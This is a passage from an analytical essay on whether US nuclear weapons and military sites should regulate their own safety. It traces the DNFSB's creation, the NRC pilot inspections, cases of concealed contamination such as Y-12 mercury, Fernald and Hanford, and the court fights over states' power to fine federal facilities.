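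Two Senate committees drew up competing designs for the board. Under the bill from John Glenn's Governmental Affairs Committee, as Peach described it, DOE could refuse a recommendation that the board thought important for public health only if it showed that the change was infeasible or unfunded, or obtained a presidential exemption on national security grounds. If DOE called a change infeasible, the president would have to certify to Congress that it was, or order DOE to make the change. If the change was unfunded, the facility would have to close unless the president asked Congress for the money. Sam Nunn's Armed Services Committee preferred an advisory board whose recommendations the Secretary of Energy could decline.

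The compromise Congress reached in 1988 was closer to Nunn's design. It created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), whose recommendations the secretary may reject after giving reasons. Under the *Board Enabling Legislation*, nothing the board does or fails to do in reviewing a new plant may delay construction.

Congress stopped short of creating a regulator mainly on national security grounds, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1998). A regulator with the power to license can close a plant, and Congress wanted that decision to stay with the official responsible for the warheads. The Armed Services Committee also believed that DOE had managed its safety responsibilities well, and quoted the National Research Council's praise for the contractors. That belief is hard to reconcile with what Peach told one of the committee's subcommittees. He described the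 cooling problem at Savannah River, and said that DOE documents showed managers at Fernald putting production ahead of workers' safety.

### The 1995 committee

In January 1995 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary appointed a 25-member committee to consider whether outsiders should regulate DOE's nuclear sites. Its co-chairmen were John Ahearne, a former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and Gerard Scannell, a former head of OSHA. In its report that December, the committee concluded that DOE had used secrecy to deflect public scrutiny, and that the contamination and the cost of cleaning it up were "clear evidence" that self-regulation had failed.

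The committee proposed to divide the work among existing agencies:

- Either the NRC or a restructured DNFSB would regulate the safety of every DOE nuclear facility.
- OSHA would protect workers, except where its rules could interfere with nuclear safety, for instance where material might start a chain reaction.
- EPA would keep its authority over pollution.
- States would have much the same part as they have in regulating private industry.

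The committee's approach combined elements of both positions. Ordinary regulators would handle ordinary hazards, and a specialist body could handle nuclear hazards if it had the power to regulate. The committee cared more about that power than about which agency held it.

A second group of federal employees, mostly DOE staff, worked out the options in 1996. Sharing the job between the NRC and the DNFSB would cost the two agencies $50 million to $60 million a year. Giving it all to the NRC after ten years, and abolishing the DNFSB, would cost $150 million to $200 million. O'Leary chose the more expensive option, and the NRC's commissioners voted to support it in March 1997.

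The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board opposed the plan. Licensing involves formal hearings and appeals that outsiders can join, and the Board feared that opponents of nuclear weapons would use these to stall the plants, and that even a short delay might make other countries doubt the American deterrent. It also cited DOE's estimate that complying with the new system would cost the department at least $1.4 billion in the first five years, whereas the Board's own work had cost the government less than $15 million a year. These objections are serious, particularly the one about delay, but the Board had a stake in the outcome because the plan would have abolished it.

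### The pilot inspections

O'Leary's successor, Federico Peña, wanted evidence before asking Congress for a new law. In November 1997 DOE and the NRC agreed to try "simulated regulation", in which NRC staff would inspect DOE sites as if the NRC regulated them. The agencies planned to cover six to eight facilities over two years, but finished only three: the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, a radiochemical centre at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and a storage basin for spent fuel at Savannah River. OSHA ran its own trials at Berkeley and Oak Ridge, after an earlier one at a laboratory in Illinois.

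The NRC's inspectors found little wrong and could have licensed Berkeley and the Oak Ridge centre immediately. Savannah River needed some changes first, but none of its problems required prompt action. In *External Regulation of DOE Facilities*, Greta Dicus (1999), the NRC's chairman, told Congress on the agency's behalf that DOE's requirements, "when adhered to", generally made a plant about as safe as the NRC's own would.

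OSHA found more, recording 75 violations at Oak Ridge. It classed 54 as serious, and two needed immediate correction. It calculated that a private employer would have owed $75,000 in fines there and $58,000 at Berkeley. OSHA officials said they would expect similar results at commercial sites of that size.

The agencies disagreed about the cost. DOE estimated that switching to NRC regulation would cost it between $7 million and $23 million at the three sites, and perhaps $75 million more at Berkeley if the NRC enforced its rules strictly. In testimony to Congress, Gary Jones of GAO traced the $75 million to a 1992 estimate for dismantling two disused accelerators (Jones 1999, *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety*). The laboratory was going to dismantle them anyway, now expected to pay about half as much, and had given DOE the newer figure. The NRC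 had also said it would probably waive the relevant rule.

In February 1999 a third energy secretary, Bill Richardson, told Congress that DOE would not seek outside regulation. He wrote that many of the expected benefits "have not been demonstrated", and that costs and difficulties appeared to outweigh them. Jones thought this contradicted the pilots' results, and the cost figures look inflated. Richardson's argument about benefits was stronger, since inspectors who find few nuclear safety problems have little to improve. But the pilots covered no weapons facilities, so they could not show what outside regulators would find where the hazards and secrecy were greatest.

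The NRC had doubts about the weapons sites too. A 2000 House bill would have given it oversight of all DOE's nuclear facilities at once, which could overwhelm the agency, according to the NRC's *Legislation to Improve Safety and Security Oversight of the Department of Energy* (2000). Its advice on a single waste project at Hanford already cost $2.4 million a year, at least 15 years before the NRC could have any regulatory role there. The NRC preferred to begin with the simpler research laboratories and take on the weapons and cleanup sites over several years.

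Congress then asked DOE for a plan to transfer only its ten science laboratories to outside regulators. DOE replied in July 2002 by proposing more study, according to Jones's (2002) House testimony, *Observations on Externally Regulating Nuclear and Worker Safety in DOE's Science Laboratories*. The contractors who ran most of DOE's science work all favoured outside regulation if DOE cut back its own oversight. The major ones thought they could then manage with up to 30 percent fewer safety and environmental staff. Jones also noted that Britain and France already used outside regulators for parts of their nuclear weapons research.

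### Where the three views part

Self-regulation depends most on insiders reporting their own failures, because nobody else is checking. The evidence so far suggests that insiders often know about a hazard and don't fix it. DOE's studies had anticipated the N-reactor panel's findings, and OSHA told GAO that complying with its pilot findings would mostly mean fixing hazards that someone had already identified. Either an adviser or a regulator could help by making it embarrassing or expensive to do nothing. If insiders conceal what they know, an overseer also needs the power to inspect.

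The two camps that want outside control disagree about fines. Mark Schroeder, a DOE lawyer, had called fines a grant programme for the states, and the DNFSB agreed with him that they would only take money from safety work. Officials in the first Bush administration predicted that states would use fines to raid the federal treasury. *Sovereign Immunity and the National Nuclear Security Administration* (Schefski, Perkins and Werner, 2001) reports that this did not happen, which may be because the fines were too small to matter. Percival supported fines but doubted that they would change agencies' behaviour much, since the average penalty that states had sought from federal sites in 27 waste cases was $4,750. He also noted that contractors could often pass their fines back to the government. If an agency pays from its own budget, a large fine might get its attention, but it could also delay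 the cleanup.

Supporters of an advisory board have to show that officials will keep following its advice when it has no power to enforce it. By late 1998 no secretary had rejected any of the DNFSB's recommendations, a better record than Peach's warning would suggest. But the board was only nine years old, and Congress had created it when the weapons plants were a national scandal. A secretary under less pressure could more easily ignore the board, or accept its recommendations and then do little to carry them out.

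The last dispute is over whether courts can fill the gap. Justice David Souter, writing for the Supreme Court in 1992, doubted that a federal agency would defy an injunction backed by coercive fines, which are meant to make it obey an order. If he was right, states can manage without fines for past violations. The DNFSB worried that litigation would be too effective and tie up the weapons programme for years. In Peters's experience as a state lawyer, suing a federal agency strained a state's budget and might fail, so states sometimes compromised on their authority instead.

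## How hidden harms came to light

We can use the known cases to check whether insiders report their own failures. For each case, we can ask when the hazard began, when insiders knew about it, when the people at risk found out, and who told them.

### Mercury at Y-12

In the 1950s, the Y-12 weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used millions of pounds of mercury to separate lithium-6, an ingredient of hydrogen bombs. A great deal of the mercury escaped, much of it into East Fork Poplar Creek, which runs through the town. A study for the state health department, *Mercury Releases from Y-12 Lithium Enrichment* (1999), used classified and open files to piece together who had known about the releases.

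In 1955 staff at K-25, a plant near Y-12, wrote in an internal memo that mercury downstream had risen sharply and that they suspected Y-12 was the source. The danger probably looked modest then. Y-12 held most of the world's mercury and monitored its waste water mainly to keep track of a valuable metal. Scientists did not realise until the late 1960s that microbes in water turn mercury into methylmercury, a nerve poison that builds up in fish.

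After that, ignoring the warnings was harder to excuse. In 1970, Y-12 staff found elevated mercury in fish from the creek. Scientists at Oak Ridge's research laboratory later asked for money to monitor the creek but did not get it. The lithium work was secret, so staff at the other Oak Ridge sites did not know that Y-12 had been releasing mercury. In 1977, the government asked Union Carbide, the contractor, to work out how much mercury was missing. Two employees spent two weeks on the task and produced a ten-page report. They found that about 550,000 pounds had spilled or escaped, and they could not account for another 1.9 million. The government classified the report because the quantity of mercury used was secret.

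In December 1981 Steve Gough, a biologist at the laboratory, and his brother Larry, a government geochemist, collected plants near the creek. Shriver and Cable's *Government Reveals Oak Ridge Mercury Releases* reports that one sample held more mercury than the US Geological Survey's laboratory had ever measured in a plant. Steve Gough's employer confiscated the samples and reprimanded him for insubordination, and he left in June 1982. Later that year Tennessee officials learned in talks with DOE that classified reports on the mercury existed, and a state employee mentioned them in a newspaper interview. The *Appalachian Observer*, a local paper, then requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, and DOE released a censored version of the 1977 report on 17 May 1983. The plant's own history, Y-12's *Union Carbide's Last 20 Years in Oak Ridge* (2013), credits the release to the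 newspaper's request.

In a column published by Y-12 (2012), an employee of 41 years defended the secrecy. He argued that people who weren't there cannot know why the secrets seemed so vital, and pointed out that the plant had tested its workers for mercury and rotated them away from it. There may well have been a reason to hide the quantity of mercury, since a rival could perhaps have used it to estimate how much lithium the plant was making. But the public could be warned about the fish without being told the quantity. Tennessee put up warning signs in late 1982, months before the report came out, and they revealed nothing about bombs. DOE also did more than stay silent. A state official told Congress that DOE had led him to believe the losses were no more than 200,000 pounds.

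The delay probably did affect people's health. The Oak Ridge Health Agreement Steering Panel, which oversaw the state's research, concluded in *Releases of Contaminants from Oak Ridge Facilities and Risks to Public Health* (1999) that Oak Ridge's various releases had probably harmed some people. One of the two groups at greatest risk was unborn children whose mothers regularly ate fish from the waters downstream in the 1950s and early 1960s. Those children were adults by the time DOE released the report.

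### Uranium at Fernald

The uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, was officially called the Feed Materials Production Center, and for years many neighbours assumed it made animal feed. They learned otherwise in 1984, when the Department of Energy announced that a dust collector had released about 300 pounds of enriched uranium oxide. The department also disclosed that three private wells outside the plant had tested positive for uranium three years earlier (Gerhardstein and Brown, 2005, *The Benefits of Community Medical Monitoring at Nuclear Weapons Production Sites*).

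Of the weapons-plant cases, this comes closest to self-reporting. The dust had escaped between September and early December, so DOE announced it fairly promptly. But the trouble with the wells went back further than 1981. *Information on Three Ohio Defense Facilities* (1985), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor, describes how DOE's predecessor found high levels of uranium in the plant's sewer in 1973. The sewer overflowed onto the soil when it rained. Government overseers repeated their concern for four more years. Fernald decided in 1978 to build a basin to catch the overflow, but funding delays held it up. A consultant later concluded that the overflow had probably contaminated the wells.

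Sedam (1984), in *Occurrence of uranium in ground water*, treated anything above 10 micrograms of uranium per litre as unusual for the area, and found up to 430 in wells sampled in 1981 and 1982. Ohio's environmental agency had also sampled groundwater in 1981. So outside bodies had some of the facts too, but the community heard nothing until 1984.

Fernald's own annual environmental reports for 1980 to 1984 showed airborne releases within DOE's limits every year. But outside experts whom DOE hired found corroded sampling probes and badly placed monitors. Until July 1985, the plant had no air monitors beyond its fence. DOE's limits were also generous. In February 1985 EPA set new limits at a twentieth of DOE's, and calculated that Fernald would have exceeded them in almost every year of its history, in 1956 by a factor of 125. Fernald's officials objected that EPA had assumed the dust was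 finer than it was, and that coarser dust would cut the doses tenfold. Even if they were right, the 1956 releases would have been more than ten times the new limit.

Neighbours sued, and researchers used documents from the lawsuit to make better estimates of the plant's total releases. One of the researchers told The Washington Post in 1989 that only a handful of 430 potential sources of dust had gauges, and that many of the gauges did not work. DOE has since estimated that the plant released over 100 tons of uranium dust into the air, more than 600 times the release DOE announced in 1984, and over 70 tons into a river. Spiegel, the judge in the case, noted in *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* that the government and its contractor had recognised when they built the plant that some hazardous material would seep into neighbours' land and wells.

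According to Connor's *Hot Water* (1989), Senator John Glenn of Ohio was alarmed enough by what he found at Fernald to ask GAO to study the whole weapons complex. By September 1986 GAO had completed four reports for him, the last on soil and groundwater contamination at nine facilities.

### Hanford and the Green Run

In February 1986 DOE released about 19,000 pages of historical records on its Hanford plutonium site. Citizens' groups had been pressing for the records, and a Spokane newspaper had been reporting on the site. The records showed that Hanford had released very large amounts of radioactive iodine in the 1940s. Iodine-131 settles on pasture, passes into milk and collects in the thyroid gland, so small children are most at risk.

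They also revealed an experiment now known as the Green Run. To extract plutonium, workers dissolve used reactor fuel in acid, which releases iodine-131. This iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so Hanford normally let the fuel cool for about three months first, leaving less than a two-thousandth of the iodine. In December 1949 it dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and still held a quarter of its iodine-131. Roughly 8,000 curies went up the stack, compared with fewer than 30 released in the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The experiment's purpose was apparently to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the air. Nobody warned the people downwind, who found out 37 years later.

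In December 1989, The Harvard Crimson's *US Failed to Reveal Radiation Hazards* (1989) described the records of an October 1948 meeting at which advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission discussed plutonium particles escaping into Hanford's air. The advisers knew enough to worry about workers' health, but decided against recommending a temporary shutdown to fix the problem. Also in 1948, officials at Oak Ridge proposed telling retiring workers if they had received too much radiation. According to The Washington Post, the advisers rejected the proposal and decided that departing workers should instead be told about the care the government took to protect them.

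Hanford's management of its waste tanks was better, though slow. Hanford suspected in 1956 that one of its single-walled tanks was leaking high-level waste, and in 1968 it started building double-walled replacements. It kept using the old tanks until 1980, and eventually identified 28 more that leaked and 31 that might have. Its records of past spills were still poor in 1986, the year of the document release. When GAO audited the site that year, Hanford's draft list of old waste sites had 337 entries and left out at least 200 unplanned releases. The auditors thought the true total could be 750 or more.

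### The Rocky Flats raid

On 6 June 1989, dozens of FBI and EPA agents with a search warrant entered Rocky Flats, a plant that made plutonium parts for warheads, and began seizing records. Workers had told investigators about illegal waste handling, and DOE's own staff had described some of the plant's waste facilities as illegal in a 1986 memo.

A criminal investigation can overcome several obstacles that stop an ordinary inspector. Agents with a warrant do not need the agency's cooperation, and a grand jury can compel testimony. Some of the practices at the plant were unsophisticated. May (1993), in *United States Department of Energy v. Ohio*, mentions contractors spraying radioactive and hazardous liquids into ponds, hoping the liquids would evaporate.

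In March 1992 Rockwell International, which had run the plant for DOE, pleaded guilty to ten violations of hazardous waste and water pollution law, five of them felonies, and agreed to pay $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no individuals at either Rockwell or DOE. The grand jurors had heard evidence for more than two years and wanted to charge people at both organisations, so they wrote their own report. The judge released only an edited version, and by then a Denver weekly had published an account of the report.

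The plea established in court that the contractor had broken the law, which no negotiated cleanup agreement could have done. But it also prevented a trial, which would have made the evidence public and shown how much DOE had known. Much of that evidence stayed under seal.

### The human radiation experiments

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the nuclear weapons programme injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients, most of whom did not know what they were being given. The doctors wanted to learn how quickly the body gets rid of plutonium so that they could set safety limits for plutonium workers.

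A 1986 congressional staff report described the injections and other experiments, but few people noticed. Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the *Albuquerque Tribune*, spent years working out who the patients were, partly through records requests, and published their names and stories in November 1993. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary responded by opening the department's files. In January 1994, President Bill Clinton set up an advisory committee with access to secret records across the government.

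The committee's October 1995 report identified nearly 4,000 government-sponsored radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974, many of them harmless studies with tiny amounts of radioactive tracer. It also found that officials had kept some experiments secret because they feared embarrassment and lawsuits. A 1947 memo from the Atomic Energy Commission gave those reasons explicitly. The findings on secrecy are the most relevant to self-regulation because they show that an agency trusted to decide what must stay secret had used that power to protect itself.

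### Camp Lejeune's water

Drinking water at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina, contained industrial solvents from 1953 to 1987, according to Water Online's *Landmark Study Finds Alarming Cancer Rates Among Camp Lejeune Service Members, Staff* (2024). The main ones were the degreaser trichloroethylene and a dry-cleaning fluid from a shop just outside the base. The contamination involved no weapons secrets. An Army laboratory noticed solvents in 1980 because they interfered with a routine test, and a private laboratory identified them in 1982. The base began closing the contaminated wells in late 1984. In April 1985 it told families in one housing area that their water had contained traces of chemicals. Many people who had already moved away heard nothing until the late 1990s.

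It took until 2024 to get a good answer to whether the water had given people cancer. Roll Call's *Landmark study documents cancer cases among Camp Lejeune victims* (2024) reported that the Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR), a federal health agency, had spent nearly ten years searching health records in every state.

The researchers compared people at Lejeune with people at Camp Pendleton, another Marine base where similar people did similar work and the water had no known solvents. Recruits have to be fit, so they tend to be healthier than the general population, and comparing them with other Americans could have hidden real harm. ATSDR's *Cancer Incidence Study* covered about 155,000 people who had served or worked at Lejeune between the mid-1970s and mid-1980s. Roll Call gives just over 163,000 for Pendleton. Some news reports used larger totals, about 211,000 and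 224,000.

The team then counted cancers diagnosed between 1996 and 2017, using 54 cancer registries, and adjusted for age, sex, race, education, and rank or type of job.

| | Camp Lejeune | Camp Pendleton |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers among Marines and Navy personnel | 12,083 | 12,144 |
| Rate per 100,000 a year | 354 | 335 |
| Cancers among civilian workers | 1,563 | 1,416 |
| Rate per 100,000 a year | 1,301 | 1,372 |

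Overall cancer rates were similar at the two bases. The rate was about 6 percent higher among Lejeune's service members than among Pendleton's, and about 5 percent lower among its civilian workers. The differences were larger for some cancers. Lejeune's service members developed acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, at 1.38 times the Pendleton rate. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.03 to 1.85, so the data fit anything from almost no increase to nearly double the rate. For all myeloid cancers together, the ratio was 1.24 (interval 1.03 to 1.49). The researchers also found raised rates of thyroid cancer among service members, and of one type of breast cancer and some lung cancers among civilian workers. ABC 17 News' *More cancers linked to tainted water at Camp Lejeune* lists others, including some lymphomas.

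ATSDR has also studied deaths among service members from both bases. In its latest update, which followed them up to 2018, it counted 19,250 deaths among 159,128 people from Lejeune and 21,134 among 168,406 from Pendleton. About 12 percent of each group died, so here too researchers have to look for any effect in specific diseases.

The pattern is what one would expect if the solvents caused some cancers, but ATSDR had no smoking histories, so it could not check directly whether Lejeune's Marines smoked more. ATSDR's earlier *Mortality Study of Marine and Naval Personnel* looked for signs of a difference in smoking by including heart disease, chronic lung disease and stomach cancer, which smoking causes but which nobody has linked to these solvents. If Lejeune's Marines had smoked more, deaths from those diseases should have been higher too. A few cancers are also likely to look raised by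 chance when researchers test many at once. Even David Savitz of Brown University, a consultant to the claimants' lawyers, said that the results cannot count as final proof, according to *More Cancers Linked to Contaminated Water at Camp LeJeune*.

The late start weakened the evidence. The count is missing cancers diagnosed before 1996 and anyone who died before then, although the first people in the study had arrived more than twenty years earlier. The study also leaves out the wives and children who drank the same water at home, and everyone who left the base before the 1970s.

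### Red Hill

The Red Hill case shows how quickly a hazard can come to light when the people at risk can smell it. The Navy stored fuel in huge underground tanks above an aquifer near Honolulu. On 6 May 2021 a pipe burst, and around 20,000 gallons of fuel drained into a fire-suppression pipe. The Navy reported a small spill and said it had recovered nearly all the fuel. Its fuel records showed a shortfall, but nobody traced it.

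The fuel sat there until 20 November, when a vehicle struck the pipe and the fuel spilled near a well that supplied drinking water to about 93,000 people. The Navy announced a leak but said the water was safe. About a week later, families in military housing began complaining that their tap water smelled of fuel, and some fell ill. The Navy said at first that it had no sign of a problem, while Hawaii's health department advised people not to drink the water. The Navy confirmed the contamination on 2 December.

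Nobody seems to have known in May that drinking water was in danger, so this looks more like carelessness than a cover-up. The people exposed were the Navy's own families, but the state warned them more clearly than the Navy did.

### Mayak

The Soviet Union had no independent courts or free press to force a disclosure. On 29 September 1957, a tank of high-level waste exploded at Mayak, a plutonium plant in the Urals, after its cooling failed. Radioactive material fell across a strip of countryside a few hundred kilometres long. Over the next two years, the authorities moved more than 10,000 people out, mostly without telling them why.

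Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London, mentioned the disaster in *New Scientist* in 1976, assuming that Western experts already knew about it. The head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish, so Medvedev reconstructed the accident from Soviet journal papers on radioactive lakes and wildlife. Their authors had not explained where the radioactivity came from. In 1977 the CIA released files under the US Freedom of Information Act showing that it had received reports of an accident years earlier. The Soviet government admitted the explosion in 1989.

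### How long it took, and who told

The dates below are approximate in places, particularly for when insiders first knew.

| Case | Hazard began | Insiders knew | Public learned | Delay after insiders knew | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium injections | 1945 | 1945 | 1993, in detail | 48 years | Local newspaper, records requests |
| Hanford's airborne releases | 1944 | By 1948 | 1986 | At least 38 years | Citizens' groups, local newspaper, records requests |
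| Green Run | 1949 | 1949 | 1986 | 37 years | The same |
| Mayak explosion | 1957 | 1957 | 1976 abroad, 1989 officially | 19 or 32 years | Exiled scientist |
| Mercury at Y-12 | 1950 | 1955 | 1983 | 28 years | Laboratory scientist, state officials, local newspaper, records request |
| Camp Lejeune's water | 1953 | 1980 | 1985, in part | 5 years | Notice from the base |
| Uranium in wells at Fernald | By 1973 | 1981 | 1984 | 3 years | DOE announcement, after a separate leak |
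| Waste at Rocky Flats | By 1986 | 1986 | 1989 | 3 years | Workers, criminal investigators |
| Red Hill fuel | May 2021 | May 2021 | November 2021 | 6 months | Residents, state health officials |

The public waited decades to learn about the harms insiders knew of by the 1950s, but five years at most for those insiders discovered in 1980 or later. Secrecy may explain the difference, because all the long delays involve classified work and most of the short ones do not. Changes in the law could also explain it. Congress passed the Freedom of Information Act in 1966 and strengthened it in 1974, and most of the pollution statutes date from the 1970s. There are too few cases to separate the two explanations.

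The Soviet government took 32 years to admit to the explosion at Mayak, and the American government took at least 28 years to admit to comparable secrets of the same period. A free press and independent courts evidently did little to speed up disclosure while the files stayed closed, but they made much more difference afterwards. Members of Congress held a hearing in Oak Ridge within two months of the Y-12 disclosure, and Fernald's neighbours sued within weeks of the announcement there.

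In these cases, hidden harms came to light most often through local newspapers and records requests, usually with help from an insider. A reporter can't request a document without some idea that it exists. The *Appalachian Observer* knew what to ask for because a state employee had mentioned the classified reports, and it also knew about Steve Gough's samples. State officials mattered at Y-12 and again at Red Hill, where they had their own duty to protect the water. Criminal investigators played a role only at Rocky Flats, and they also relied on workers.

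The agencies mostly kept records of their failures in memos, surveys and inventories, without which outsiders would have had little to request. But they seldom told the people at risk unless pressed. The dust leak at Fernald and the 1985 notice at Camp Lejeune are the best counterexamples, though in both cases the agency had already known about contaminated water for years.

### Hazards that left no scandal

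These cases don't show how often self-regulation fails, because they are famous for problems that stayed hidden for a time. If a plant manager finds a leak on Monday and fixes it by Friday, it never reaches a newspaper or a table like this one. Naval Reactors may have dealt with hundreds of problems that way. The table could therefore make self-regulation look much worse than it usually is.

The table also omits hazards that are still secret, which biases it in the other direction because their delays are still growing. The delays in recent decades may look short partly because any slow disclosures from those years haven't happened yet.

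A fairer test would start from a list of sites and count how many were breaking the rules. May summarises some figures of this kind that Congress had by 1991. Federal agencies' rates of compliance with environmental law were generally 10 to 15 percent below private industry's, and their rate of non-compliance with the Clean Water Act was twice as high. GAO had found in 1986 that half of the federal sites handling hazardous waste had at least one violation. These figures cover civilian agencies as well as the military, and they include only violations that inspectors could see.

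## Immunity waivers and fines between government agencies

By the 1980s almost every major pollution law applied to federal sites, but those sites still broke the laws more often than private firms did. In 1990 the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Environmental Laws at Federal Facilities* described the dispute as being over "what remedies are available, and to whom". Congress and the courts argued about this for more than twenty years, mostly over a handful of words. Courts kept finding that Congress had not clearly consented to some form of enforcement, and Congress kept amending the laws to add the missing words.

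### Permits and "all requirements"

Under the air and water laws of the early 1970s, federal agencies had to comply with federal, state and local "requirements" to the same extent as any person. Kentucky argued in *Hancock v. Train* that federal sites therefore needed its air permits, and *EPA v. California* raised the same question about water permits. The Supreme Court ruled against the states in both cases in 1976. Schefski and colleagues attribute the rulings to the statutes' wording, which lacked the "requisite degree of clarity" and did not subject federal sites to "all" state requirements. A federal plant still had to meet a state's pollution standards, but the state could not use a permit to apply those standards to a particular chimney or pipe.

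The Court added that if Congress disagreed, it "need only amend the Act to make its intention manifest". Later that year Congress passed RCRA, which required federal sites to comply with "all" requirements, procedural as well as substantive, and expressly mentioned permits. Congress then put similar wording into the air, water and drinking water laws, and declared that it was only clarifying what it had originally meant.

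DOE still denied that RCRA applied to its weapons plants. Environmental groups sued over Y-12 in Tennessee, where mercury pollution had just become public, and the state joined them. A federal judge decided the case, *LEAF v. Hodel*, in April 1984. According to Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Legal Envtl. Assistance Found. v. Hodel* (1984), the judge held that applying RCRA to Y-12 was "consistent with the AEA", the Atomic Energy Act. DOE had produced no evidence that RCRA would force it to reveal protected data. If DOE was worried about national security, it could ask the president for an exemption, and the court would not consider those concerns until DOE had asked.

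The judge also found that Y-12 was discharging pollutants at places its water permit did not list. DOE argued that the groups should have challenged the permit within 90 days of its issue, and that the court should let EPA decide whether DOE had violated it. The judge rejected both arguments and ordered DOE to comply, but did not fine it for its past violations or stop work at the plant.

### Why "all" did not include punitive fines

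In 1986, Ohio sued DOE for a penalty over the uranium plant at Fernald, which lacked a required RCRA permit. The two sides settled nearly everything except whether DOE was liable for the penalty, and they agreed how much it would pay if the courts found that it was. DOE accepted that it needed permits and that it could face coercive fines for disobeying a court order. It claimed immunity only from punitive fines, which punish past violations.

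Two lower courts sided with Ohio, though they disagreed about which sections of the laws allowed the fines. In 1992 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed them, holding that neither the waste law nor the water law allowed the fines.

Ohio relied partly on the sections that allow citizen suits. These list the United States as a "person" whom a citizen can sue, and they let the court apply the statute's civil penalties. But the penalty sections use the general definition of "person", which leaves out the United States. Justice David Souter concluded that Congress had made the government a person for the purpose of being sued, but not fined. He noted that Congress had said explicitly elsewhere in the same statutes when it wanted a special definition of "person" to govern a whole section.

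The phrase "all requirements" in RCRA failed for a different reason. A requirement is something a site must do, such as hold a permit or file a report. "All requirements" meant that every such rule applied to federal sites, but it didn't specify whether a state could punish past violations or only get an order to secure future compliance. So Souter looked at the examples Congress had given: permits, reporting, injunctions, and the sanctions a court uses to enforce an injunction. Each of them helps a regulator check compliance or secure it in future, and none punishes an earlier violation. He called the lack of any punitive example "powerful evidence" that Congress had not meant to allow punitive fines. The section's last sentence supported this reading, because it waived immunity from sanctions only where a court was enforcing an injunction.

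Ohio had a stronger argument under the water law, which made the United States liable for "civil penalties arising under Federal law". Ohio argued that its own penalties qualified because EPA had approved its programme. Souter replied that a penalty in a state statute arises under state law, even if federal law permits it. Congress could not have meant the federal penalty section either, since that section did not cover the United States. The phrase therefore had no obvious purpose. Souter admitted that it "tugs toward a more expansive reading", and offered several guesses about why it was there, including "Perhaps someone was careless." But courts read waivers of immunity narrowly, so the unclear wording did not waive the government's immunity from punitive fines.

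Ohio had also argued that agencies would not comply without the threat of punishment. Souter conceded that an agency "may break the law where it might have complied voluntarily" if it had faced punitive fines. But he thought a court order could still make it comply, and that coercive fines could cost just as much once they began. He is probably right about what happens after an order, but this doesn't answer Percival's point that an agency faces no penalty for waiting until someone catches it.

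### The 1992 Act and the NNSA statute

The U.S. Congress responded within months with the *Federal Facility Compliance Act of 1992* (1992), which extends RCRA's waiver to all civil and administrative penalties, "regardless of whether such penalties or fines are punitive or coercive in nature". This time Congress used the Court's own distinction to make the waiver's scope clear. The Act also gave EPA the same power to penalise federal waste sites that it had over private ones. DOE advised President George H. W. Bush to veto the bill, but he signed it on 6 October 1992.

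The 1992 Act amended only the waste law. In 1999, senators introduced a bill to do the same for water, noting that the Act had not changed the Court's ruling on the Clean Water Act (Congressional Record, 1999).

Later that year Congress passed another vaguely worded statute. After allegations of spying at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, it created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) within DOE and required the new agency's administrator to ensure that it complied with "all applicable environmental, safety, and health statutes and substantive requirements". State attorneys general worried about the word "substantive". Permits are procedural, and the sentence looked more like the wording that had failed in 1976 than its replacement. If a court treated it as a new waiver specific to the NNSA, the rule that courts read waivers narrowly might free the weapons plants from state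 permits, orders and fines.

According to Schefski and colleagues, GAO disagreed. It read the sentence as an instruction to the administrator that had no effect on immunity, and thought "substantive requirements" meant DOE's own safety orders. Another section kept existing laws in force for the NNSA "unless otherwise provided in this title". The attorneys general called GAO's reading strained and replied that the disputed sentence might be such an exception.

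House and Senate negotiators had written the text in conference, so other members could not amend it on the floor. Representative John Dingell tried to send the bill back for clearer wording and lost. The chairmen of the two armed services committees wrote in a letter that the new law "does not amend any existing provision of law granting sovereign immunity". The Clinton administration had threatened a veto, partly over environmental enforcement, but the bill also contained a military pay rise, and the president signed it.

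GAO's reading seems more natural, since Congress would be unlikely to excuse an agency by telling it to comply. But the states lost in 1976 and 1992 even though their readings also seemed natural. The chairmen's letter may not help them either, because the Supreme Court had already held that a committee report cannot clarify a waiver whose text is unclear.

### Did waste compliance improve faster than water compliance?

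The 1992 Act created a rough natural experiment by letting states fine federal sites for past violations of the waste law but not of the water law. Compliance with the waste law then improved greatly relative to compliance with the water law, as one would expect if fines change conduct.

Siegel's *Report on federal facilities environmental compliance* (2004) quotes EPA's figures up to fiscal 2002. EarthVision Environmental News' *Federal Facilities Get Compliance Report Card* (2000) gives EPA's figures for 1993 to 1998. FedCenter's *Feds Still Improving 25 Years After Passage of the Federal Facility Compliance*, published on a government website for federal environmental staff, gives a different set of waste figures.

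| Federal sites in compliance | Fiscal 1993 | Fiscal 1998 | Later | State fines for past violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste, EPA's reports at the time | 55% | About 88% | 94% (2002) | Yes, from October 1992 |
| Hazardous waste, FedCenter | 44% | 88% | About 90% (2018) | Yes, from October 1992 |
| Water pollution | 94% | 61.5% | 52% (2001), roughly 65% (2002) | No |
| Drinking water | Above 90% | Above 90% | | Yes, after a later amendment |
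| Air | 84–90% | 84–90% | | Disputed |

The two waste series may differ only on 1993. EarthVision reported that compliance rose "about 33 percent" between 1993 and 1998. If that means 33 percentage points, EPA's original series went from 55 to 88 percent, which matches the second series for 1998. EPA may have revised its 1993 data, or someone may have copied the wrong number, since 55 percent compliance means 45 percent noncompliance, close to the 44 in the second series. Either way, compliance rose by at least 33 points in five years.

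FedCenter says that for its waste series, EPA counts the sites inspected in a given year that were not in "significant" noncompliance, the most serious level in EPA's databases. A site with only minor violations therefore counts as compliant, so a rate of 94 percent does not mean that 94 percent of sites obeyed the law.

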